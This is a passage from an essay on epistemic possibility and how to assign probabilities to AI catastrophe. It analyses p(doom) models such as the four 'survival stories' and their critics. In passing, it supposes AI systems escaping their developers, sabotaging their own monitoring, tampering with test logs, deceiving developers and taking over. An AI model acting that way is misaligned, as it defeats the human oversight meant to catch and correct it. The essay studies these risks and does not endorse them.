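We can rule out almost nothing if doing so requires knowledge that logically entails the outcome is false. Even surveillance footage that appears to show the butler committing the murder doesn't entail his guilt, and no finite set of tests entails that a model lacks an ability. A company that says it has ruled something out must be using a lower standard, such as a probability below some threshold, and it should state that standard.

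### Possibilities that a calculation would rule out

Entailment is usually too strict a test of whether evidence rules something out, but it is too generous in mathematics, because every mathematical truth follows from any body of knowledge. The test would imply that people have already ruled out every mathematical falsehood, including those nobody has yet detected.

Chalmers deals with this by distinguishing strict from deep epistemic possibility. Something is strictly possible for a person if it might be so given what she knows, and deeply possible if it might be so before anyone knows anything. In the idealised version he mostly uses, something is deeply possible if no amount of reasoning could rule it out without help from experience. For example, mathematicians needed more than 350 years to refute the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and some whole number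 n greater than 2. The claim was never deeply possible in this idealised sense, even before they refuted it. It was possible only in the everyday sense, which Chalmers explains roughly as meaning that people could not easily come to know otherwise.

Much of what we want to know about an AI model is of the same kind. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. If the weights, input and any random draws are fixed, the output follows by arithmetic. So if a network with certain weights would refuse a certain request, it was never deeply possible that it would comply, even if nobody has run the calculation. Which requests users will send, however, is an empirical question.

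*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and we haven't worked that out. We have to look at the coin to remove the first uncertainty, but we can remove the second by thinking.

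*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how likely a model is to produce a specified output when its prompt is drawn at random from a given distribution. In its setting, the model always picks its top-ranked next word, so only the prompt is random. The weights and the distribution fix the probability of the output, but nobody can run the model on every prompt, and sampling may not reveal the probability. If it is one in a billion, a million random prompts have a 99.9% chance of never producing the output. A billion user prompts from the same distribution would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

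Researchers therefore look for other ways to estimate the number. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Three steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, for example, give a probability of one in a billion. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) works directly from the weights, which is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. The paper conjectures that such methods can match any estimation procedure, given a record of how the network was trained. If that is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. But the conjecture is unproven, and a network with random weights is much simpler than a trained language model.

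These estimates are probabilities for facts that arithmetic has already settled, and standard probability theory does not permit them. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, a coherent person must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The Dutch book argument has the same consequence, because a bookmaker who has done the calculation can take money from anyone who hasn't.

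Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the demand. Their algorithm treats credences as prices in a market that reopens every day, where a share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and trading programs look for patterns in the prices. The prices meet the weaker demand if no trading strategy that a program can compute reasonably fast makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum. To find such prices, the algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader would not buy or sell.

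If no fast program can predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. If it stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling and make unlimited money. Similarly, given a series of claims that a model will comply with particular harmful requests, the price of each claim would settle near the model's overall rate of compliance, until some trader found a better way to predict when it complies.

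This shows that credences about unfinished calculations can have a reasonable standard, but it doesn't give anyone a usable number for a real model. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm can't prioritize the claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Another approach is to admit more scenarios. Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, objects that on Chalmers's idealised notion nobody could learn anything from logic, yet engineers do learn something when software proves that a design meets its specification. Jago would admit impossible scenarios unless they are obviously impossible, like those with round squares or with 0 equal to 1. The boundary is vague because people differ in what they find obvious. Chalmers considers similar notions, such as counting a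 claim as possible if a fixed amount of reasoning cannot refute it. He regards it as an open problem to construct the scenarios without either admitting everything or implying that people know all the consequences of what they know.

### "It is raining and it might not be raining"

Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, argues against an assumption behind the disputes about whose knowledge counts, namely that "might" describes what somebody knows. "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" sounds odd because people normally present themselves as knowing what they assert. But it could easily be true, and "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" sounds fine. "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" still sounds defective. If "it might not be raining" just meant "for all I know, it is not raining", the second supposition should be as acceptable as the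 first.

The difference matters in planning. A safety team can't suppose that a model has dangerous goals and might not have them, but it can suppose that the model has them and nobody knows it, and then ask which safeguards would still work.

It is hard to say what is wrong with the sentence "it is not raining and it might be raining." If its two halves can be true together, we should be able to suppose them together, but we can't. If they can't be true together, then "it might be raining" implies that it is raining, which is absurd.

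Yalcin's solution is to evaluate each sentence against both a world and an information state, which is a set of worlds. "It is raining" is true if it is raining in the world, while "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one world in the information state. "Suppose" replaces the information state with the worlds that fit the supposition. Supposing that it is raining and might not be is impossible because it would require a set in which every world has rain and at least one doesn't.

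This account also handles "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs". For Yalcin, the sentence is true as long as Fido's beliefs don't rule out an intruder. If "might" described knowledge or belief, the sentence would be true only if a dog had beliefs about his own mind.

He also asks us to suppose that there is no lead on Pluto and that nobody has any evidence either way. Might there be lead on Pluto? He finds it natural to say no, although nobody in the story could rule it out. This example is less convincing because a reader can also take the point of view of the people in the story and say yes.

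On Yalcin's view, someone who says "might" is proposing that everyone in the conversation treat the possibility as open, rather than reporting a fact about herself. "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" poses a difficulty for this view because it sounds like a research finding. Yalcin replies that people in such conversations try to keep their assumptions in line with what the experts know. The question of whose knowledge counts remains, but as a question about which body of information a conversation should try to match.

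To handle "probably", Yalcin adds weights to the information state. It now divides the worlds into cases, marks some as open and gives the open ones weights that sum to 1. "Probably A" is true if the cases in which A holds have more than half the weight. In the four-case example, the researcher gives 0.6 of the weight to cases in which someone builds powerful AI, so by her weights someone probably will. If we suppose that someone does build it, the share of the weight on conflicting goals is 0.3 / 0.6, or exactly half, so it is not true that its goals will probably conflict with ours. Her weights leave the probability of human extinction undefined, because her four cases don't separate the futures in which everyone dies from the rest.

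Yalcin also distinguishes expressing a credence from reporting it. If Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses her confidence, but she is talking about the fleets, not her own mind. This distinction helps explain how Hubinger and Lambert can disagree about the risk of extinction even though neither has misreported his own opinion. If each is expressing a credence, they are talking about the same future and recommending different attitudes to it.

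Sarah Moss gives probabilities a larger role in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, where she treats the meaning of a sentence as a set of probability assignments instead of a set of worlds. In her later book, which MacFarlane (2019) discusses in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, she argues that a credence can amount to knowledge. On her view, to believe that snow is likely is just to have a high credence in snow, not to have a belief about frequencies, evidence or anyone's state of mind. Suppose that 60% of the crowd at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and that Elwood is in the crowd. A credence of 0.6 that he climbed the fence is justified. But the organisers don't *know* that he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception.

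MacFarlane sees a difficulty because knowledge has to be true. Suppose I toss a fair coin and don't look. I know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. When I look, I will know that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails. Either would conflict with what I know now, so judged by what I know now, my future self will be wrong. MacFarlane avoids this by making truth relative to the person judging, which Moss rejects. Someone who claimed to know that catastrophe is 10% likely would face the same problem once the outcome was clear.

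### Weights on the open scenarios

Ordinary uses of "probably" may not need numbers. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, show that a theory of "at least as likely as" can get the standard inferences right with weaker rules than those of probability. But not every ranking works. An influential earlier theory implied that if A is at least as likely as B and at least as likely as C, it is at least as likely as "B or C". This is false for a fair die, where rolling a 1 is as likely as rolling a 2 and as likely as rolling a 3, but less likely than rolling a 2 or a 3.

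If someone does want a number, the weighted-possibilities reading defines it as follows:

Pr(A) = weight of open scenarios where A holds / weight of all open scenarios

The formula also explains updating. The researcher earlier gave figures for the worst case, in which nobody stops a powerful AI with conflicting goals, and for an AI system escaping from its developer. Together, these figures divide her weight as follows.

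| | An AI escapes | No AI escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Any other case | 0.18 | 0.72 |

If an AI escapes, the scenarios in the right-hand column are no longer open. The worst case then has 0.06 of the remaining 0.24, or 25%, the same result that Bayes' rule gave. She only had to remove the scenarios that the evidence excluded, without reconsidering any of her weights.

To use the formula, she needs scenarios detailed enough to distinguish the outcomes she cares about. She also has to decide whether to include scenarios that calculation could rule out. If she uses Chalmers's idealised scenarios and already knows a network's weights, the network gives the same reply to a given prompt in every scenario. Any particular reply then has a probability of 0 or 1, and she may not be able to tell which.

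The weights can be her own credences, in which case the formula only organises opinions she already has. Or they can measure evidential support, starting from what the philosopher Timothy Williamson, as quoted by Yalcin, calls "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". Giving every scenario the same weight, as many people would like to do, needs its own argument.

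Whatever the researcher knows gets probability 1, because it holds in every scenario still open to her. Williamson accepts this consequence, since he identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. This is demanding, because people claim to know many things they would not bet their lives on. If the researcher knows that her test logs are genuine, no scenario still open to her includes the model tampering with them. The probability of tampering is therefore 0, and excluding more scenarios can't raise it. If she later finds signs of tampering, she has to say that she no longer knows the logs are genuine, or never did, and put back the scenarios she had removed.

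## Listing the possibilities and weighting them

The simplest way to weight the open scenarios is to list the possible cases, give them all the same weight, and count. This is one of the oldest definitions of probability, and it works well for dice. For AI, it gives the same event different probabilities depending on how the list divides the future.

### Equally possible cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible. If they are not, we must first work out how possible each one is, which he called "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

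Laplace's example is a coin thrown twice. There are four equally possible results, and three of them include at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. Jean d'Alembert had counted only three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice), because there is no need for a second throw if the first lands heads. Treating these as equally possible gives 2/3. Laplace replied that they are not equally possible, because heads at once has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others has a probability of 1/4.

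Critics object to the phrase "equally possible". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, possibility does not come in degrees, so the phrase seems to mean "equally probable", which would make the definition of probability circular. Laplace explained that we are equally undecided about such cases, but it is hard to see what being equally undecided could mean other than giving the cases equal probability.

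The economist John Maynard Keynes stated the rule without the troublesome phrase in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and named it the principle of indifference. If the evidence gives no reason to choose between cases, they get equal probability. He then criticised the principle at length. One difficulty is what counts as a reason. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we assume that colour doesn't affect which ball comes out, but it matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and we draw with a magnet. So before using the principle, we have to judge that the known differences between the cases are irrelevant, which is already a judgement about probability. Keynes tried to repair the principle by requiring that any relevant evidence about one case be matched by corresponding evidence about the other. In his review of the book, Ramsey (1922) thought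 that the repair had failed.

The principle still seems right when someone has hidden a prize behind one of three doors. It is much less convincing for the researcher's four cases, in which nobody builds powerful AI, someone builds it with acceptable goals, someone builds it with goals that conflict with ours but people stop it, or someone builds it with such goals and nobody stops it. We know a good deal about how these futures differ, and few people would call all of that knowledge irrelevant. Equal weights might still be useful as a starting point for what someone should think before looking at any evidence. But they would then have to give everyone the same starting point, and they do not.

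### One catastrophe, several probabilities

Let "catastrophe" mean the last of the four cases. The table gives its probability when every item on a list has equal weight.

| List | Items | Catastrophes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The four cases | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| The four cases, with "nobody builds it" split into "nobody can" and "nobody chooses to" | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
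| The four cases, with the catastrophe split into "everyone dies" and "some people survive" | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Every combination of answers to three yes/no questions | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |

The three questions are whether someone will build powerful AI, whether its goals would conflict with ours if someone did, and whether people would fail to stop it if they conflicted. If the answers are independent and each is as likely to be yes as no, all eight combinations are equally probable, and only three yeses produce the catastrophe. Nobody builds powerful AI in four of the eight, its goals are acceptable in two, people stop it in one, and the catastrophe happens in one. Listing four cases resembles d'Alembert's method of counting, and listing eight combinations resembles Laplace's. Laplace could defend his method by pointing to the similarity of a coin's two faces, but nothing similar makes yes as likely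 as no in any of the questions about AI.

In an example from Keynes, someone who knows nothing about the size of countries has no reason to favor any one of France, Great Britain and Ireland as the place where a man lives. If all three are equally likely, he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the same person also has no reason to think him more likely to live in the British Isles than in France. Keynes did not think that knowing the names of more parts of a place was evidence that more people live there. By the same reasoning, describing five ways for AI to seize power does not make a seizure more likely than describing two.

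The same problem arises with measured quantities. Suppose we know only that powerful AI will arrive in 5 to 20 years. If all arrival times in that range are equally likely, the probability that it arrives within 10 years is 5/15, or 1/3. But we could describe the same range by saying that developers will cover 5% to 20% of the remaining distance per year on average. Arrival within 10 years then requires an average of at least 10% a year. If all speeds in the range are equally likely, the probability of that is 10/15, or 2/3. Keynes made this argument about the volume and density of a substance.

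The choice of list can determine whether we can learn from evidence. Suppose a company has three AI models, each of which either would or would not sabotage its own monitoring. If we give the eight combinations equal weight, discovering that the first model would do it leaves the probability for the second at 1/2. If we instead give equal weight to the four possible totals (none, one, two or three saboteurs) and divide each total's weight equally among its combinations, the same discovery raises the probability for the second model to 2/3. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured weighting the totals equally, which allows learning from experience, but infinitely many other weightings also allow it.

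Physicists face a similar choice when they count the ways particles can occupy states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, photons follow one way of counting and electrons another, which nobody could have discovered by reasoning from ignorance instead of by experiment. We have no such experiment to determine which list of possibilities about AI deserves equal weights.

### Four survival stories

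A list can also help someone who has opinions about each item but not about the total. This is how Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), estimate p(doom). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two main ways for each to be false:

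- Technical plateau: building such systems proves too hard. Against this, they argue that AI could speed up its own improvement, and that millions of systems with merely human-level abilities might be dangerous enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. They think that a serious accident offers one of the more plausible routes to a ban.
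- Alignment: the systems have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity. They could be indifferent to people, but they would still compete with us for resources and might resist our control.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and over thousands of years even small risks add up.

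Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. The results therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade.

Humanity is destroyed if all four stories fail. Writing T, C, A and O for their success, in the order above, the calculation is

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

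Each factor is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so the formula is correct even if the stories depend on one another. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work out results for several imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
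|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

These figures are correct, but two others in the preprint are not. For someone who gives each story a chance of success between 0.05 and 0.25, it gives a p(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 31.6%; 24% would be right if the chances went up to 0.30. The preprint also states that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their probabilities of doom. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, a ratio of about 2.9.

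Neither slip affects the main conclusion, which is that p(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%". In support, Cappelen and colleagues point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance needs at least a 75% chance of survival by alignment or oversight to keep p(doom) below 5%. The arithmetic is right (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05), but the requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a 50% chance of survival by alignment and, if that fails, a 50% chance by oversight already give 75%. Rory Svarc, in a published reply, suggests judging Cappelen and colleagues' objections to the survival stories by whether they make it unreasonable to give any story a credence of 0.9 or more. Even if they do, p(doom) could still be below 5%, since a person who gives one story 0.7 and the other three 0.5 has a p(doom) of 3.75%.

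The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also less neutral than it looks. Even odds on each of the two original premises would give 25%, and equal weights on the five possible endings (four kinds of survival and one of destruction) would give 20%. A person can't consistently hold all of these views, because even odds on each plateau story imply a 75% chance that the first premise is false, not 50%. The model is therefore more useful to someone who has separate reasons for each of the four numbers than to someone who enters 0.5 because she has no idea.

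### Splitting oversight

In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi considers someone who has no idea how likely each story is. He accepts even odds for each as a starting point but argues that they lead to a p(doom) above 6.25%. People would probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which would itself have to be aligned, so he splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work. Dividing the 50% chance of successful oversight equally between the two kinds gives the second kind 25%. Oversight then fails with a probability of 0.75, and p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%.

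Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which is also unavailable once bans have failed because it works by banning powerful AI. That leaves a third of the 50% and raises p(doom) to about 10.4%. He describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% as roughly 33%, but it is 50%.

This result depends on the list, as the earlier ones did. If n kinds of oversight share the 50% equally and only one is still available, p(doom) is 12.5% × (1 − 1/(2n)). Anyone can push the figure as close to 12.5% as they like by thinking of more kinds that would already have failed.

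Grossi's numbers are also inconsistent. He assumes that if alignment succeeds, oversight by aligned AI is certain to work. Since alignment has a 50% chance, such oversight must have at least a 50% chance overall, but he gives it 25%. Correcting this would use up the whole 50% he allows for oversight, leaving nothing for the other methods, and p(doom) would be 12.5%.

More importantly, the moderate optimist's 50% is the probability that oversight works given that alignment has failed, so it already excludes any method that this failure rules out. Grossi's argument is a good warning to someone who chose 50% while imagining trustworthy AI supervisors. She should lower her number, but how much depends on what she imagined, and perhaps on how completely alignment has failed, since any systems that are still aligned may help.

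His better objection is that a failed attempt at a ban could leave safety research short of money, making people less able to oversee a powerful AI when it arrived. The model has a single entry for "no lasting ban", which covers both worlds where a ban failed and worlds where none was attempted. Someone who thinks the difference matters can estimate the chance of oversight in each case and average the two, weighted by how likely each case is.

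### The catch-all

Cappelen and colleagues note that one could add "other survival stories" to the list, and they leave this to the reader. A catch-all for anything not already listed makes the list complete by definition, but someone still has to give it a weight.

Grossi tries 50% for the catch-all, which halves the moderate optimist's p(doom) to 3.125%. He then supposes that the catch-all turns out to contain four equally possible stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, which would lower p(doom) to 0.39%. He concludes that no number or range for the catch-all has a sensible basis, and that we can therefore only state p(doom) conditionally on it.

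The fall to 0.39% comes from changing the weight of the catch-all without saying so. If four further stories each have even odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.75%, whereas the catch-all had 50%. Naming the contents of the catch-all doesn't justify that increase. To keep the total at 50%, each of the four stories should get a chance of about 16%, given that the ones before it have failed, and p(doom) then stays at 3.125%. The discovery might also bring evidence that survival is easier than it seemed, in which case any change in the total should be based on that evidence.

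Grossi's conclusion holds even though the example is faulty. If c is the probability that an unlisted story saves humanity when the four listed ones have failed, the moderate optimist's p(doom) is 6.25% × (1 − c). Because the model does not specify c, she can conclude only that her p(doom) is at most 6.25%.

Leonard Dung, another philosopher, centres his published objection on this point. He argues that the four stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives, so their product gives an upper bound. His example is a multipolar future with many AI systems of superhuman ability. Some or all of them are beyond human control and have goals that conflict with ours, but none can take over because the others might stop it. He doesn't think a catch-all solves the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of futures without some concrete idea of what is in it.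 Defining "oversight" broadly enough to include the multipolar future doesn't help either if the person assigning oversight a probability never thought of that future.

Dung also proposes describing specific ways in which AI would destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities, without counting any future twice. The sum is a lower bound because some ways will be missing from it. If it exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. This is a useful check, although both bounds are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them.

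In their response of December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues accept the multipolar future as a fifth story. They agree that in principle their model gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. If you estimate the chance that a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, you might miss some, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason not on your list.

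The comparison helps less than they suggest. We know why people miss parties because we have seen many people miss them, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. The response also adds a story that the original paper treated only as an unusual kind of oversight. If the moderate optimist gives this fifth story even odds too, her p(doom) drops from 6.25% to 3.125%. Even without the fifth story, 6.25% is only an upper bound, and p(doom) is at least 5% only if c is no more than 20%.

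The list can also omit ways that AI leads to disaster. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a race to build AI might lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone has built a powerful system. In their model, this would count as a plateau, and so as survival. The product is thus an upper bound on the probability of destruction by extremely powerful AI, but not on the probability of all disasters that AI helps to cause.

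Whether a future counts as survival or catastrophe can depend on the definitions used. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in prosperity but have lost all influence over the long-term future. If AI systems permanently took over world government but otherwise left people to flourish, Cappelen and colleagues would call it survival, while Sienicki and Sienicki would call it an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki's three outcomes can also overlap, so adding their probabilities could count the same future more than once.

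### When someone thinks of a new case

The researcher's four cases all involve a single powerful AI with a single set of goals. Suppose she reads Dung and realises that there might be several powerful AIs with different goals, none able to overpower the rest. Her four cases had seemed to cover everything, and she had no catch-all, so her credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 already add up to 1. She has to lower some of them to give the new case any weight.

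She can't use Bayes' rule to add the new case, because it only redistributes weight among cases she has already considered. Decision theorists have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between her credences in the old cases the same. If she gives the new case 0.2, she multiplies each old credence by 0.8 and gets 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The first case is still four times as probable as the last. If she later rules out the new case, Bayes' rule divides the others by 0.8, which restores her original credences.

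The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, which she has to choose herself. It also doesn't apply when the new idea only describes an old case in more detail. Suppose she reads about an AI that releases a virus to keep people from stopping it. That future was already part of the worst case, so she should divide the existing 0.1 and leave the other credences alone. If she added it as a new case with a credence of 0.2, her total for catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 0.28 just because she had learned a detail.

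Keeping the ratios is reasonable only if the discovery gives her no evidence about how likely the old cases are relative to each other. Discovering the multipolar future may well give her such evidence. Once she takes seriously that several developers could have powerful AI at the same time, she may also think it more likely that people with a friendly AI could stop a hostile one. In that case, the third of her old cases should become more likely relative to the fourth, which changes the 2 to 1 ratio between them.

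She could have avoided most of this by including a catch-all from the start. If she had assigned 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08 to the possibilities she listed and 0.2 to "something else", she could now move perhaps 0.15 from the catch-all to the multipolar case and leave the rest unchanged. But she might also conclude that if she overlooked such an obvious possibility, she has probably overlooked others, and keep more than 0.05 in the catch-all.

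### Whether a credence avoids the problem

A person who treats probability as degree of belief may think none of this affects her, because she never said the cases were equally probable. If her credence in catastrophe is 0.1 and her credences obey the axioms, it stays 0.1 whether she lists two futures, four or eight. This is an advantage over the principle of indifference, which can give one event two probabilities.

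It does not apply to everyone who talks of credences. Moderate objective Bayesians want credences to stay as even as possible between the basic outcomes, so they have to decide which outcomes are basic. Suppose the evidence fixes only the probability that someone builds powerful AI, at 0.6. If we spread this evenly over the three cases in which someone builds it, one of which is the catastrophe, the catastrophe gets 0.2. If we first divide the catastrophe into "everyone dies" and "some people survive", there are four cases with 0.15 each, and the catastrophe gets 0.3.

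Followers of de Finetti do not need basic outcomes, but they still have to get their prior credences from somewhere. If the researcher arrived at 0.1 by thinking through four cases, a different list might have led her to a different number without making her credences inconsistent. Her credences are consistent, but they may depend on a list she would reject if she examined it. Dung's remark about futures that nobody has explicitly considered applies to her as much as to the survival stories.

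Breaking a credence into factors does not necessarily make it better founded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also builds p(doom) from four probabilities, and describes its values as "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives". One of its scenarios comes to 20%, which is within Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. This agreement gives the experts' figures for p(doom) little extra support, because the guesses draw on those same figures. It would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen the four values without knowing Amodei's estimate.

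So a credence avoids the contradiction but can still depend on the list. Some critics of the principle of indifference would replace the single number with an interval. Someone who wants to keep a single number can at least estimate it from two lists. Suppose the researcher judges the two premises directly and gets 25%, then works through the four survival stories and gets 6.25%. She can't hold both, and averaging them would hide why they differ. On the first list she gave humanity a 50% chance of never building extremely powerful AI, and on the second a 75% chance. She can now investigate the narrower question of whether technical obstacles and bans together deserve the extra 25 points.

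## Moving from "it might happen" to a number

For the possibilities that matter here, a credence should nearly always be above zero, but that barely limits its size, because 10⁻¹⁵ is above zero too. People who have no list of cases, or don't trust the one they have, often start from a single possibility they can't exclude. They reason that AI might kill everyone, so the probability isn't zero, and with so much at stake even a small probability is a reason to act. This skips the step of estimating how small the probability is.

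### Whether an open possibility needs a positive credence

Regularity is the rule that every possibility must get a credence above 0. The main argument for it is that Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of 0, so someone with a credence of 0 that AI systems can deceive their developers would keep it even after reading a thousand transcripts of deception. David Lewis thought it unreasonable to start out like this, since such a person would refuse to believe some claims whatever the evidence.

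A second argument uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0 in an event should be willing to promise to pay a million dollars if it happens, and ask for nothing in return. She can't gain from the promise, and for all she knows she could lose. This argument is weaker than one based on a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, but the promise still looks like a bad bargain.

Regularity is hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. Imagine a fair lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. Each ticket might win. If each had a probability of one in a million, two million tickets would together have a probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive number, however small, leads to the same problem, so every ticket must get 0 although one will win. The zeros don't add up to 1 either, so anyone who accepts the example has to stop applying the addition rule to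 infinitely many cases. De Finetti was willing to do that, but others doubt that such a lottery makes sense.

Tossing a coin forever avoids that complication. The probability that a fair coin lands heads on the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. The probability that it lands heads every time must be lower than all of these, and the only such number from 0 to 1 is 0. Yet nothing rules the sequence out. Some defenders of regularity reply that the probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this doesn't help. If the probability of heads on every toss is x, the probability of heads on every toss from the second onwards should also be x, because it is the same kind of sequence started one toss later. But to get heads every time, the coin must land heads on the first toss, with probability 1/2, and then on all the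 others, with probability x. So x = x/2, and x is 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender can still deny that the two sequences must be equally probable, but must then say that it matters when one starts counting.

Regularity also conflicts with the standard probability axioms for mathematical claims. The axioms require a probability of 0 for any false claim about a digit of pi, even a digit that nobody has calculated.

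None of this does much to justify a credence of 0 in an AI catastrophe. The researcher is considering only four cases, so she can give each of them positive credence without breaking any axiom. The probability that someone first switches on a powerful AI at a particular instant may be 0, but the probability that it happens some time in 2031 need not be. A credence of 0.1 in the worst case satisfies regularity, and so does one of 10⁻¹⁵.

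### A risk as any nonzero probability

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) relies on a positive probability to defend a well-known argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had objected that a machine far better than people at almost everything would also be better at ethics. If it began with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, they argued, it would see that killing everyone for paperclips was wrong and would change its goal.

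Häggström replies that the machine would judge any proposed new goal by the goal it already had, and changing its goal would usually not lead to more paperclips. He admits that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls, but not to zero, and since a risk is "a nonzero probability that something will go wrong", he still concludes that there is a risk.

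On that definition, the conclusion means hardly more than that AI might cause a catastrophe. Even a new kind of toaster would pose an existential risk if someone could tell a coherent story in which it ended humanity. Häggström explains in a footnote that people tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", which he does not mean. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at roughly 10%. He argues for that figure at length in a book, and it does not follow from the argument he defends here.

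Häggström's treatment of the Tall Order is more useful for someone who already has a number. Suppose she thinks the probability of catastrophe is 12% if the Tall Order is false and 0 if it is true. If her credence in the Tall Order is 20%, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.12 × 0.8, or 9.6%. If her credence is 50%, the probability is still 6%. To get it below 0.1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure of the Tall Order. Assuming no risk if the Tall Order is true is also generous, because Häggström points out that the true morality might not favour us. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral AI might turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

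### The nontrivial probability gambit

The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad disagree about how large the number must be to matter. Their dispute began with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important reasons for acting now. Much of the case for preventing extinction depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe is high today but will soon fall and stay very low. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average, and preventing one catastrophe would gain little.

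Thorstad argued in 2022 that the hypothesis is probably false. Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that a probably false hypothesis can still dominate the calculation. Suppose one model of the future has a probability of 1% and puts the value of preventing extinction at 1,000,000 units. The other has a probability of 99% and puts it at 1 unit. The expected value, which is the average weighted by probability, is

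0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10,000.99

Nearly all of it comes from the model that is probably wrong. The next table varies that model's probability.

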